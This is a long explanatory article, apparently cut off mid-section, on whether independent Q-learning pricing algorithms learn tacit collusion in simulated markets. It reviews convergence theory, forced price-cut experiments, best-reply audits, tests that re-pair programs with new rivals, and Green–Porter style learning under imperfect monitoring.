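# Independent Q-learning in pricing games: collusion when rivals' actions are hidden, and what convergence guarantees say about it

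## What are independent Q-learners, and when do they count as colluding?

Q-learning is a trial-and-error method for estimating the payoff from each available action in each situation. Christopher Watkins proposed it in 1989 for a single decision-maker in an environment with fixed rules. Economists have since used it to simulate markets in which several Q-learning programs set prices against one another. Each program is an independent learner, meaning that it updates its estimates from its own actions and payoffs and treats the other programs as part of its environment. Such programs often settle on prices above the competitive level, although nobody instructs them to and they exchange no messages. Researchers dispute whether this is collusion or a failure to learn, and the answer depends partly on what each program can observe of its rivals.

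The simulations stand in for real markets, which are hard to inspect because firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), whose experiments set off much of the current debate, cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) cites a count of more than 130 companies selling pricing software in 2021. Q-learning is a convenient substitute for this software because a few parameters describe it completely, but no one has shown that sellers commonly use it.

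### The repeated pricing game

In each period of a repeated pricing game, the same firms set their prices simultaneously, customers respond, and each firm collects its profit. The standard benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per firm, in which no firm could earn more by changing only its own strategy. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium price of the one-period game, which can be above cost when the firms' products differ. The monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit. Any price above the competitive one is supracompetitive, whatever causes it.

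Two scales place an outcome between these benchmarks. The profit gain is

(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

so that 0 marks the competitive outcome and 1, or 100%, the monopoly outcome. The price index, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, use, applies the same formula to prices.

The price and profit scales are not interchangeable. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulate, unit cost is 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. Profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price, so two firms that both price 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price collect about 87% of the possible profit gain. Small positive values also need careful interpretation, because the programs choose from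 a grid of 15 prices. Calvano and colleagues point out that firms that merely round the competitive price up to the next grid point show a profit gain of about 12%.

A game with two prices is enough to follow most of the arguments. Two firms each choose a high or low price, and the table gives a firm's own profit for the period.

| Own price | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
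| High | 10 | 1 |
| Low | 14 | 4 |

A firm earns more by charging the low price whether its rival charges high (14 rather than 10) or low (4 rather than 1). Both firms charging low is therefore the only equilibrium of the one-period game, and low is the competitive price. High is the monopoly price, since the firms together earn 20 when both charge it, 15 when one undercuts, and 8 when both charge low. The game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the firms took turns undercutting each other, each would average 7.5, a profit gain of 58%. The profit gain therefore measures how much the firms earn, not which strategies they use.

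### How a Q-learner updates

A Q-learner keeps a table with one entry for each combination of state and action. The state is whatever the program conditions its next action on, for example the prices that both firms charged last period. The entry Q(s, a), or Q-value, is a running estimate of the total profit, present and future, from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-looking action ever after. Each period the program rewrites a single entry, the one for the state it was in and the action it took:

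Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

The bracketed term is a new estimate of the Q-value, equal to the profit just earned, π, plus the discount factor δ times the highest Q-value in the new state s′. The discount factor, between 0 and 1, measures patience. At δ = 0.95, the value used throughout the two-price game here, a profit of 1 next period counts as 0.95 today. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves toward the new estimate, from no change at α = 0 to full replacement at α = 1.

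Suppose α is 0.1, both firms charged the high price last period, and the entry for charging it again is 100, the highest in that state. The program charges the high price. If the rival does too, the profit is 10, the state stays the same, and the fresh estimate is 10 + 0.95 × 100 = 105, so the entry rises to 100.5. If the rival cuts its price, the profit is 1 and the game moves to a new state, where we suppose the best entry is 80. The fresh estimate is then 1 + 0.95 × 80 = 77, and the entry falls to 97.7. The formula has no term for the rival's price, which affects the update only through the profit and the next state.

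A program that always took the action with the highest Q-value would never test its estimates for the other actions, so it also needs to explore by sometimes trying them. In epsilon-greedy exploration, the program picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q-value. Calvano and colleagues let ε shrink over time as e<sup>−βt</sup>, where t counts periods. In their most closely studied case, β is 0.000004, so ε is still about 67% after 100,000 periods and falls below 2% only after roughly a million. Learning is also slow because each period updates only one entry in the Q-table, which has 3,375 entries when there are two firms and 15 prices.

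### Why the convergence theorem fails when rivals learn

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that a single Q-learner finds the best possible policy if it keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate declines at a suitable pace. The proof also requires a stationary environment, meaning that the profit and next state that follow a given action in a given state always come from the same probability distribution.

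A rival that learns violates this last condition. In the worked example, charging high after a period of high prices led to a new estimate of either 105 or 77, depending on whether the rival cut its price. If the rival cut its price in a fixed share of such periods, the program could average the two outcomes to get a sound estimate. But the rival is updating its own table, so the share changes over time. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes Q-learning in this setting as misspecified because last period's prices alone do not determine how the rival plays.

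Exploration also makes a rival's early choices almost random. Against a random rival, low earns 9 on average while high earns 5.5, so each program first learns to charge low. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) describes the strategy that the program tries to learn as a moving target, and derives how far ε must fall before strategies that support high prices can be equilibria. With the profits of the two-price game, the paper's condition implies that threatening to answer a price cut with low prices forever becomes an equilibrium strategy only once ε drops below about 0.48. Until then, a rival's random cuts trigger the punishment so often that the expected gains from cooperation are too small to deter undercutting.

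No general theorem therefore guarantees that independent Q-learners settle down, or that they settle on an equilibrium if they do. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) point out that researchers understand the single-agent case well but know little about several learners together. Q-learners can still settle down, and can still reach an equilibrium, and an experimenter can check for both afterwards. If a rival's strategy has stopped changing and responds only to prices recorded in the learner's state, the learner again faces a stationary problem. The experimenter can then compute the best reply to the rival and compare it with the strategy the learner found.

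### High prices and collusion

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, distinguishes collusion from the high prices it produces. For example, firms could lobby a government for a price floor and enjoy supracompetitive prices without colluding. Under Harrington's definition, firms collude when they use strategies containing a reward-punishment scheme, in which a firm can expect its rivals to keep to the high price if it does, and to turn aggressive if it departs from that price. Collusion is tacit when firms sustain high prices this way without communicating. Because no court enforces the arrangement, the punishment must be severe enough to deter departures and credible enough that firms expect it.

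The two-price game shows how such a scheme can hold. Let each firm charge high at first, go on charging high as long as nobody has ever charged low, and charge low forever once somebody has. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Against a rival that follows it:

- charging high in every period is worth 10 + 0.95 × 10 + 0.95² × 10 and so on, which sums to 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200;
- cutting the price brings 14 once and 4 in every later period. Low prices forever are worth 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80, so the cut is worth 14 + 0.95 × 80 = 90.

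Cooperating is much more profitable than undercutting. The threat is also credible, because once both firms charge the low price, a firm that went back to the high price alone would earn 1 instead of 4. But the scheme fails if the firms are too impatient, which with these profits means a discount factor below 0.4.

The game has other equilibria besides grim trigger. In one, both firms charge low in every period, whatever has happened. In another, both follow win-stay, lose-shift, charging high after any period in which their prices matched and low after any period in which they differed. If one firm cuts its price, both then charge low for one period and return to high. The cut is worth 14 + 0.95 × 4 + 0.95² × 200, or about 198, slightly less than the 200 from keeping the price high. Den Boer and colleagues enumerated the equilibria of a similar two-price game, among strategies that depend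 only on the previous period, and found only these three.

The folk theorem of game theory generalises the example. If the players in an infinitely repeated game are patient enough, equilibria can support any average payoffs that give each player more than the worst payoff its opponents could force on it. Chica and colleagues cite a version by Mehmet Barlo and co-authors that holds even when players remember only the previous period.

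High prices can also arise without a scheme that punishes price cuts. Suppose two programs charge the high price in every state, even when the other has just cut its price. Each firm earns 10 in every period, exactly as under grim trigger. But either program could switch to the low price, earn 14 in every period and raise the value of its profits from 200 to 280. This pair differs from a pair playing grim trigger only in how the programs would respond to a price cut, which never happens in either pair. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call collusion genuine if retaliation keeps prices up and spurious if the programs are missing an opportunity to earn more.

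Not everyone accepts that this distinction should decide what counts as collusion. Bichler and colleagues adopt an outcome-based definition from Ibrahim Abada and co-authors, under which persistent supracompetitive prices count as algorithmic collusion if learning algorithms produce them without human design. The rationale is that buyers pay the same either way. Calvano and colleagues argued in 2020, however, that firms would soon discard programs that grossly fail to optimise, and that such programs would hardly concern antitrust authorities. Their argument assumes that owners can tell when a program is failing, but a seller whose program never charges the low price earns a steady 10 and has no record of the 14 it forgoes. The reward-punishment definition is still more informative about how the programs behave, because it distinguishes prices that would survive a better-informed rival from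 those that would not.

A punishment scheme is also hard to verify. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso require that it respond to departures from a prescribed path of prices and that the response make departing unprofitable. A drop in the rival's price after a cut meets at most the first requirement. Checking the second requires comparing the profit from following the path with the profit from the best available departure, which may last many periods rather than being a single cut.

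### Four ways of not observing a rival

Statements that Q-learners collude "without observing their rivals' actions" can refer to very different situations. What separates them is the content of the state.

| Condition | What the state holds | Entries in the two-price game | What the next price can respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past prices recorded | Both firms' last prices | 8 | A rival's cut in the last period |
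| Noisy signal | A signal such as the market price | 2 per signal value | A cut, as far as the signal reveals it |
| Blind learner | The firm's own last price | 4 | The firm's own last price only |
| Memoryless learner | Nothing | 2 | Nothing |

Calvano and colleagues' main experiments in 2020 belong in the top row. Their programs are independent learners, and their updates don't use rivals' current prices. But the programs do observe rivals' past prices, because the state records every price from the previous period, which economists call perfect monitoring. They can therefore fully represent strategies such as grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift.

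Under imperfect monitoring, firms see only a noisy signal of what their rivals did. If firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, a low price may mean that a rival produced more than agreed or that demand was weak. Edward Green and Robert Porter built the classic model of this kind of collusion. In their model, firms sometimes start punishing each other even when nobody has cheated, because ignoring low prices would encourage cheating.

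*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) studies what Courthoud calls blind learning, where the state holds only the firm's own past prices. It reports that after a forced price cut, the program that made the cut lowers its price further before returning to the high level, while its rival's price stays the same. Courthoud argues that this self-punishment fits the wording of Harrington's definition of collusion, but grants that the point is debatable. Harrington's own explanation counts against this reading, because it locates collusion in the link between one firm's conduct and its *rivals'* later conduct. Two blind learners with settled strategies can charge high prices in the two-price game, but not in equilibrium. If a rival follows a fixed blind strategy, nothing the other firm does can change the rival's future prices, so a cut brings no retaliation and the low price is the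 best reply in every period.

A memoryless learner has no state and keeps one value per price. With epsilon-greedy exploration, it closely resembles an epsilon-greedy bandit algorithm, a standard method for choosing repeatedly among options of unknown value. It cannot make its price depend on anything that happened before, so *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) treats such learners as unable to enforce high prices directly. Their only equilibrium is to charge the competitive price in every period.

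Even when a rival's price is hidden, a firm can sometimes infer it from its own profit. In the two-price game, a firm that charged high and earned 1 could infer that its rival charged low. In the market that den Boer and colleagues analyse, demand has no random shocks and each firm's sales depend only on the two prices, so a firm that knew the demand function could work out its rival's price from its own sales. A Q-learner does not make this inference. It uses the profit to adjust one entry in its table, and its next action depends only on the state and the table. Unless the designer puts the profit or the inferred price into the state, the program cannot follow a rule such as "charge low after earning 1".

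The program can still react slowly and indirectly. Repeated profits of 1 lower the table's entry for the high price until it falls below the entry for the low price, and the program switches. This makes the table a crude memory, but only while learning continues. The same distinction between what a program receives and what it can condition on applies to partial-information Nash Q-learning, a 2023 method with its own convergence guarantee. Each player sees its own action and payoff and a state common to both players, but never the opponent's action. Whether a player can respond to a price cut therefore depends on whether the common state records the cut.

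## What do Q-learners do when they can see each other's past prices?

Q-learners that can see each other's past prices usually settle well above the competitive price. If an experimenter forces one of them to undercut the other, both charge low prices for a few periods and then return to their earlier prices. Several teams have reproduced both findings. Researchers disagree about whether the threat of low prices keeps prices high, as a reward-punishment scheme requires, or whether the learners have stopped trying the prices that would earn them more.

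### The 2020 experiments

Calvano and colleagues simulated a market in which two firms sell similar but not identical products. Demand follows the logit model, a standard description of how customers divide among competing products. If a firm charges p and its rival charges r, the firm sells

q = e<sup>(2 − p)/0.25</sup> ÷ (e<sup>(2 − p)/0.25</sup> + e<sup>(2 − r)/0.25</sup> + 1)

and earns a profit of (p − 1)q, since each unit costs 1 to supply. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. The 15 available prices run in equal steps from 1.43, just below the competitive price, to 1.97, just above the monopoly price. With last period's two prices as the state, there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. The Q-tables start with the payoff that each price would bring against a rival that always prices at random.

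Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions. A session ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods in a row, or after a billion periods if that never happened. Nearly all sessions ended the first way, with strategies settling only once exploration had almost stopped. They took from about 400,000 periods, when the programs explored little, to several million, when they explored a lot. Den Boer and colleagues consider this pace too slow to matter to a firm's discounted profits.

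The team tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which exploration fades, and the average profit gain stayed between 70% and 90%. In the case it studied most closely, the gain was 85%. The programs reached such profits in different ways. In 28% of sessions they ended on the same constant price, and in 37% on two different constant prices. In the rest, prices cycled, usually with a period of two. Changes to the market lowered the profit gain but left it far above zero:

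| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms (baseline) | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, one with half the other's unit cost | 76% |
| Random demand shocks, small | 80% |
| Random demand shocks, larger | 70% |
| Identical products | over 77% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | under 60% |

The profit gain drops with more firms partly because learning is harder. The Q-table grows from 3,375 entries with two firms to about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four, while the exploration schedule stays the same. When three firms explored for longer, the profit gain rose to about 75%.

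In these experiments both firms set their prices simultaneously, which real pricing programs may rarely do. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had two Q-learners take turns instead. When only a few prices were available, the programs often reached collusive equilibria. With more prices, they increasingly produced Edgeworth cycles, in which prices fall step by step until one firm raises its price sharply and the decline starts again. These cycles kept the average price above the competitive level, although they were generally not an equilibrium.

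### The response to a forced price cut

To find out why the programs did not undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period after both had settled on their strategies. Both programs then followed those strategies again. The rival lowered its price, and in most cases the low prices ended after five to seven periods.

A price cut is usually unprofitable because the rival responds with a cut of its own. At the most common shared price, 1.78, each firm earns about 0.32 per period. The best one-period cut, to about 1.60, raises the cutting firm's profit to about 0.35. In the next period the rival drops its price by 13%, to about 1.54, and the firm that made the cut prices just above that, so each earns about 0.25. The firm that made the cut has gained 0.03 and then lost 0.07, and it loses more while prices climb back. Over all later periods,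 such a cut reduces discounted profit by 3–4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

Some details of the response also look like punishment. When the forced price cut is small, both firms price below it in the next period. Calvano and colleagues argue that a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not do this. Across the 10,000 combinations of learning parameters, harsher responses were correlated with higher profit gains, at 0.76. When the discount factor was lowered to 0.35, so that future punishment hardly mattered, the profit gain fell to 16%, close to the 12% that rounding alone can produce.

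The programs never learned grim trigger, the strategy of answering any price cut with low prices from then on. While they were still exploring, one of them would eventually have charged a low price by accident, and both would have kept their prices low until they happened to explore higher prices at the same time. A strategy that lasts through long exploration has to be able to restart cooperation.

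Calvano and colleagues also compared each program's strategy with the best reply to its rival's. In 50.5% of sessions, neither program could have done better in the states that play reached. The share was 67% when prices were constant and under 3% when they followed cycles of three periods or more. Across all sessions, the programs' discounted profit was on average only 0.2% below what a best reply would have earned. They concluded that a very clever opponent would find little to exploit in the trained programs. In states that play did not reach, the two programs very rarely both played best replies.

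### Price wars without an equilibrium

Den Boer and colleagues showed that a forced price cut can produce the same pattern when the strategies are not an equilibrium. Their example also works in the two-price game with profits of 10, 14, 4 and 1. Suppose both firms charge the low price only after a period in which firm A undercut firm B. If an experimenter makes A cut its price once, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high price. A earns 14 and 4 in those two periods instead of 10 and 10, so the cut lowers its total profit. But A never retaliates when B undercuts, so B could earn 14 in every period by always charging the low price.

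Forcing B to cut its price too would expose the problem in this small game. With 15 prices and 225 states, a strategy can have many more weaknesses. Den Boer and colleagues argue that a convincing test should include permanent price changes as well as one-period cuts.

They also simulated the two-price version of the market 1,000 times and read the strategies directly. Both programs learned win-stay, lose-shift in 41% of runs and grim trigger in 2.4%, and both always charged the low price in 3.6%. In the remaining 53% or so, the two strategies were not an equilibrium. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, so a good part of the high pricing came from pairs without a collusive equilibrium. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), which also uses a market simple enough for the strategies to be read, finds that the most successful programs learn win-stay, lose-shift.

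### Is the response a punishment?

With 15 prices nobody can list all the equilibria, but an experimenter can still examine each trained pair exactly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined 1,024 pairs, each trained for two million periods in the market of the 2020 experiments. They tested frozen policies, meaning learned strategies with learning and exploration switched off. The price index averaged 0.67, which corresponds to a profit gain of about 87%, consistent with the original result. The forced price cut also had the same effect as before. Den Boer and colleagues had objected that averages over many sessions could hide sessions that behave quite differently. Counting individual pairs removes most of that worry. The rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their old price or cycle.

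Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival again responded with a lower price, on average about 1.51 instead of the usual 1.78, and prices then recovered as they do after a cut. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found that price rises set off price wars, although a human cartel would have little reason to start one because a member charged more. They also found programs that settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalised departures from them.

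Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that a price war after a price rise is compatible with genuine collusion, because grim trigger punishes any departure from the agreed price, including a higher one. They did find it puzzling that programs should learn this by trial and error. Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree that it does not rule out a punishment scheme. But these price wars weaken the argument from small price cuts, because prices also drop below their starting level when there has been no undercutting to punish.

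The return to high prices can also be read in two ways. Once the policies are frozen, each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state, so play must eventually settle into an attractor, which is either a fixed pair of prices or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs (89%), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a single attractor that play reaches from every state, so prices in these pairs return to their old level after any disturbance. The 2020 paper reported nearly the same result, a return from every state in 92% of sessions, and took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation.

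Even without training, pairs of Q-tables often return to their earlier prices after a forced cut. Pairs filled with random numbers did so after 70% of cuts, in about 14 periods, compared with 99% and about 5 periods for trained pairs. Trained pairs also returned to higher prices than random pairs did.

But a single attractor is not evidence against punishment either. Under win-stay, lose-shift in the two-price game, play reaches the high price from every state, and both firms respond to mismatched prices the same way, whichever of them charged less. Yet win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium in which undercutting is unprofitable. The attractor result shows only that the pattern after a forced cut cannot prove that a punishment scheme exists.

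Another test put each frozen program against a scripted opponent playing grim trigger. The opponent started at a cooperative price and would have stayed there for as long as the program did. Within four periods, 1,577 of the 2,048 programs (77%) had undercut it, and they then faced low prices for the rest of the game. A program that had learned a general rule of keeping its price high to avoid punishment should have done better. The result is less informative about the original pairs, because a frozen program cannot learn which opponent it is facing, and a strategy that fails against a new opponent might still have been a good reply to the one it trained with.

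### How one price cut can fail while a longer deviation pays

To test whether each program's strategy was a good reply to its partner's, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held the partner's policy fixed and computed the exact best reply by dynamic programming, which works out the value of every state. The one-period price cut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92%), in line with the 2020 result. On average, it gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 later. Switching to the best reply, however, raised a program's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing a best reply, and both programs were doing so in only one pair.

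These findings are compatible because in the one-period test the program returns to its old strategy after the cut, whereas the best plan also replaces that strategy's poor choices in states the program has rarely visited. Some of the loss in the test comes from those choices, and some from the rival's response.

Imagine a market like the two-price game but with more prices. Both firms earn 10 per period, which is again worth 200 to each.

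- One firm cuts its price and earns 14. The rival responds, and the firm earns 4. If it then returns to its old strategy and both earn 10 again, the deviation is worth about 198, as under win-stay, lose-shift, and does not pay.
- Suppose instead that after the low-price period the firm picks a price it has never tried in that situation, and that the rival's frozen table responds with prices that leave the firm earning 12 in every later period. The whole plan is worth 14 + 0.95 × 4 + 0.95² × 240, or about 234, a gain of 17%.

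A rival's table can contain such weak spots because play narrows to the long-run prices and the few states around them as random exploration becomes rare. Entries for other states keep their starting values or reflect only a few old observations. Neither program still visits those states, so neither corrects its own errors there or discovers the other's. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compare the outcome to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's expectations are right about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently.

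The 2020 paper may have found best replies in half of its sessions because of how it tested for them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the test covered only single price changes, made in states that play reaches, after which the program returns to its learned strategy. This fits Calvano and colleagues' statement that they solved a system of linear equations, because the equations for a true best reply contain a maximum and are not linear. The one-shot deviation principle guarantees that a strategy has no profitable deviation of any length if it passes such a test in every state, but not if it passes only in the states that play reaches. In the 2020 experiments, the average shortfall over all states was 1.8%, nine times the shortfall in the states that play reached, and a longer deviation can combine many such improvements in succession. If this reading is right, the two sets of numbers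 do not conflict, but the claim that a clever opponent would find little to exploit no longer holds.

The size of the gap depends partly on how long the programs train. The 1,024 pairs stopped after two million periods whether or not their strategies had settled, and the simulation restarted them from a random state every 10,000 periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs without restarts and with the original stopping rule. The one-period cut was unprofitable in all five, and the best plan gained 10.4% on average. Five pairs are too few to estimate the average gain precisely, but they suggest that further training closes part of the gap. Nobody has yet measured how much would remain in a large sample trained this way.

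Calvano and colleagues base their 2023 case for genuine collusion on different evidence, which is how prices change with patience. They compared two ways of exploring. With the random exploration used in the 2020 experiments, programs with a low discount factor priced competitively, and prices rose with patience until the firms earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit. With optimistic initialisation, the Q-table starts with values that are far too high, so a program lowers its estimate for each price it tries and moves on to another. These programs charged high prices even with a discount factor near zero, when future punishment could not have affected their choices. Calvano and colleagues call only these latter high prices spurious, and they find the same contrast in programs without memory.

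The comparison is good evidence that future profits shape what randomly exploring programs learn. If high prices came only from a general failure to learn the benefits of undercutting, impatient programs should have charged them too. But the comparison does not test deviations that last several periods, so it does not bear on the 17.5%. Greater patience also does not always increase collusion. In the two-price market, den Boer and colleagues found that the share of runs ending in a collusive equilibrium fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1, where collusion should in theory be easiest. This is probably because Q-values become very large when future profits count almost as much as current ones, and the programs stop exploring before their estimates have caught up.

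Almost none of the audited pairs collude by the strict standard, under which neither firm can gain by any change of strategy. Still, the response to a price cut has some deterrent effect. A seller that tried a cut for one period and then went back to its old pricing would lose money in nine cases out of ten, and might well conclude that the high price was the better policy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the deterrence as incomplete, because it discourages simple experiments but not deviations by a firm that knows its rival's strategy or is patient enough to learn it.

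### Why finer price grids weaken coordination

If high prices depend on exploring a small set of states well, spreading the same exploration over more states should lower prices. With two firms and k possible prices, each firm's Q-table has k³ entries. Over two million periods of training, each entry is updated on average about 590 times with 15 prices, 16 times with 50, and twice with 100. With 200 prices, the table has eight million entries, so most are never updated.

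Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs on each grid. The average price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. The differences between pairs also shrank, to a standard deviation below 0.003 on the two finest grids, where practically every pair ended at the same price.

That price probably comes from the programs' starting values. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against a rival choosing at random from the original grid is about 1.58, which is an index of 0.24. A program that starts with the payoffs of playing against a random rival will rate this price highest from the beginning, and the programs on the finest grids probably never learned much beyond it. Their prices are still supracompetitive, but nothing suggests that the programs are coordinating.

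The 2020 experiments showed a much smaller decline, with a profit gain of 70% on a grid of 100 prices. A price index of 0.24 amounts to a profit gain of only about 37%, so the difference in scale does not explain the disagreement. Training length may explain it, because Calvano and colleagues ran their sessions until the strategies settled, which takes much longer than two million periods when the tables are large.

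### Matching programs with strangers

A firm would probably train its pricing program in a simulation, then use it against rivals it had not trained with. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested this in a version of the same market with 20 prices. During training, their pairs reached profit gains between 70% and 87%. They then froze the policies and paired programs from separate training runs that differed only in their random numbers. On average, profits fell to the competitive level. When a program was paired with a rival whose costs differed from its training partner's, the profit gain fell by 72% on average.

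Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the exercise on the 15-price grid with 2,000 random matchings, and the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. When the matched programs had settled on the same price in training, the index was still only 0.138, because they had learned different ways of returning to that price from other states. Eschenbaum and colleagues show this in two of their own pairs. Both pairs had settled on the same high price, but one returned to it from every state, while the other could settle at several points depending on where it started. A new pair made of one program from each never reached the shared price.

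Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, in which a learning system picks up peculiarities of its training data that do not hold elsewhere, in this case the habits of one particular rival. This seriously limits what such programs could do in a market, but it does not show that the original pairs lacked a punishment scheme, because strategies from different equilibria need not be best responses to each other. In the two-price game, win-stay, lose-shift and grim trigger each support the high price when both firms use them. If one firm plays the first and its rival the second, a single low price ends cooperation for good. The grim-trigger firm then charges the low price forever, and the other firm alternates between high and low, earning 1 and 4 in turn.

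High prices can return after the programs are re-paired if they keep learning. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues matched programs that had not trained together, switching exploration off but letting them keep updating their Q-tables. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, roughly what a price index of 0.134 would yield, and then rose again. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a profit gain somewhat below the original. Switching exploration back on restored the original level. Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw high prices return once the programs could learn again, but judged the process too slow to be feasible in a real market.

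A change of partners therefore interrupts high prices, but two programs that learn together for long enough usually find a way back to them. Little of the coordination they learned with earlier rivals carries over, so the firms earn low profits for tens of thousands of periods in the meantime.

Eschenbaum and colleagues did find one kind of program, the blind learner, that kept its high prices against new rivals. A blind learner's state holds only its own last price, so it cannot fit its responses to a particular rival or retaliate against a price cut. In markets with higher costs, blind learners still reached a high profit gain in training, and the gain hardly changed when they were paired with a new rival.

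## What happens when rivals' prices are hidden or only partly visible?

Q-learning programs can keep prices high even when they do not observe their rivals' prices. How they do so depends on the information in their state. If the state includes a signal of rivals' conduct, such as a market price that every firm observes, the programs can respond to undercutting, and the result may be tacit collusion. If the state is empty or includes only a program's own past price, the programs cannot respond in this way, and high prices last only as long as they have not found a more profitable reply.

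### Price wars when nobody cheats

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) sets out the standard theory of collusion when firms see only a noisy signal of their rivals' actions. In the model, firms sell an identical product and choose how much to produce. The market price falls as total output rises, but it also moves with random demand shocks. Each firm sees the price and its own output, but not the shock or the other firms' outputs. A firm cheats by producing more than its share, which lowers the price for everyone.

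The firms coordinate on a trigger price and hold output down as long as the market price stays above it. When the price falls below the trigger, they all produce the competitive quantity for a fixed number of periods and then cut back again. Green and Porter thought these rules were complicated enough that firms would need an explicit agreement to adopt them.

Let M be a firm's profit in a normal period, C its profit during a price war, n the length of a price war, and F the chance that a normal period ends with the price below the trigger. The arrangement is then worth

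V = C ÷ (1 − δ) + (M − C) ÷ [1 − δ + (δ − δ<sup>n+1</sup>)F]

The first term is the value of competing forever, and the second is what collusion adds. In the two-price game (M = 10, C = 4, δ = 0.95), the first term is 80. If false alarms never happen, the second is 120, for a total of 200. If weak demand sets off a five-period price war after one in ten normal periods, the second term falls to 84 and the total to 164.

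A firm that produces more than its share earns more today but makes a price war more likely. The agreed output has to balance these two effects, so the firms may be unable to restrict output as far as a monopolist would. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every firm knows that a low price means weak demand. They start a price war anyway, because firms would have a reason to cheat if low prices were ignored. No firm gains by sitting out the price war, since the competitive quantity is its best reply when the others produce it.

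### Q-learners that see only the market price

In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021), Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues tested whether Q-learners could learn something similar without any agreement. The team, which also ran the 2020 pricing experiments, simulated two firms with no production costs. The market price equals demand minus the firms' total output, where demand is either 290 or 310 with equal probability. Each firm chooses one of 15 outputs between 70 and 105. Each firm earns an average profit of 10,000 at the competitive output of 100 per firm and 11,250 at the monopoly output of 75.

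The demand shocks can hide cheating. If both firms produce 75, the price is 140 or 160. If one of them raises its output to 95, the price is 120 or 140, and its expected profit rises to 12,350. A firm therefore can't tell from a price of 140 alone whether demand was weak or its rival overproduced while demand was strong.

The state is only the last market price. There are 37 possible prices, so the Q-table has 555 entries instead of the 3,375 needed to record both firms' outputs. A program does not store its own last output, so it cannot infer its rival's output from an unusually low price. But both programs always have the same state, which lets them start and end a price war together.

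In all 1,000 sessions the programs settled on fixed strategies, usually after hundreds of thousands of periods. The average profit gain was 76.25%. To find out how much the hidden outputs cost them, Calzolari and colleagues varied the state and the demand shocks separately:

| What the state holds | Demand always 300 | Demand 290 or 310 | Five demand levels, 250 to 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms' last outputs | 84.16% | 79.72% | 84.42% |
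| Last market price only | 89.60% | 76.25% | 71.93% |

Comparing 76.25% with 84.16% would mix two effects, because random demand lowers profits somewhat even when outputs are visible. Calzolari and colleagues therefore subtracted the loss from random demand under visible outputs from the loss under hidden ones:

(89.60 − 76.25) − (84.16 − 79.72) = 13.35 − 4.44 = 8.91 percentage points.

With the five demand levels, the same calculation gives 17.93 points, which the paper describes as about 17. Both figures are approximate because the subtraction assumes that random demand would disrupt learning equally whatever the state contains. In the runs with larger shocks, firms also chose from 27 outputs, whereas the constant-demand results seem to come from the original 15, since they match the earlier results to the second decimal. Widening the choice of outputs alone raised the profit gain from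 about 76% to about 80%.

Without demand shocks, the programs did better when they saw only the price. Calzolari and colleagues suggest two reasons: seeing less shrinks the Q-table, so each entry gets explored more, and simpler strategies may be easier to coordinate. Results with longer memories are consistent with these explanations. The profit gain was 75.7% for programs that remembered two past prices but 64.5% for those that remembered three, although a longer memory allows every strategy that a shorter one does. Profits also stayed high with more competitors, with a profit gain of 72.7% for three firms and 66.6% for four.

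### How a fading price war replaces a clock

Green and Porter's firms have to count how long a price war has lasted. A program that stores only the last price cannot do this. If it produced the competitive quantity whenever the price was below the trigger, the extra output would keep the price there, and the price war would never end.

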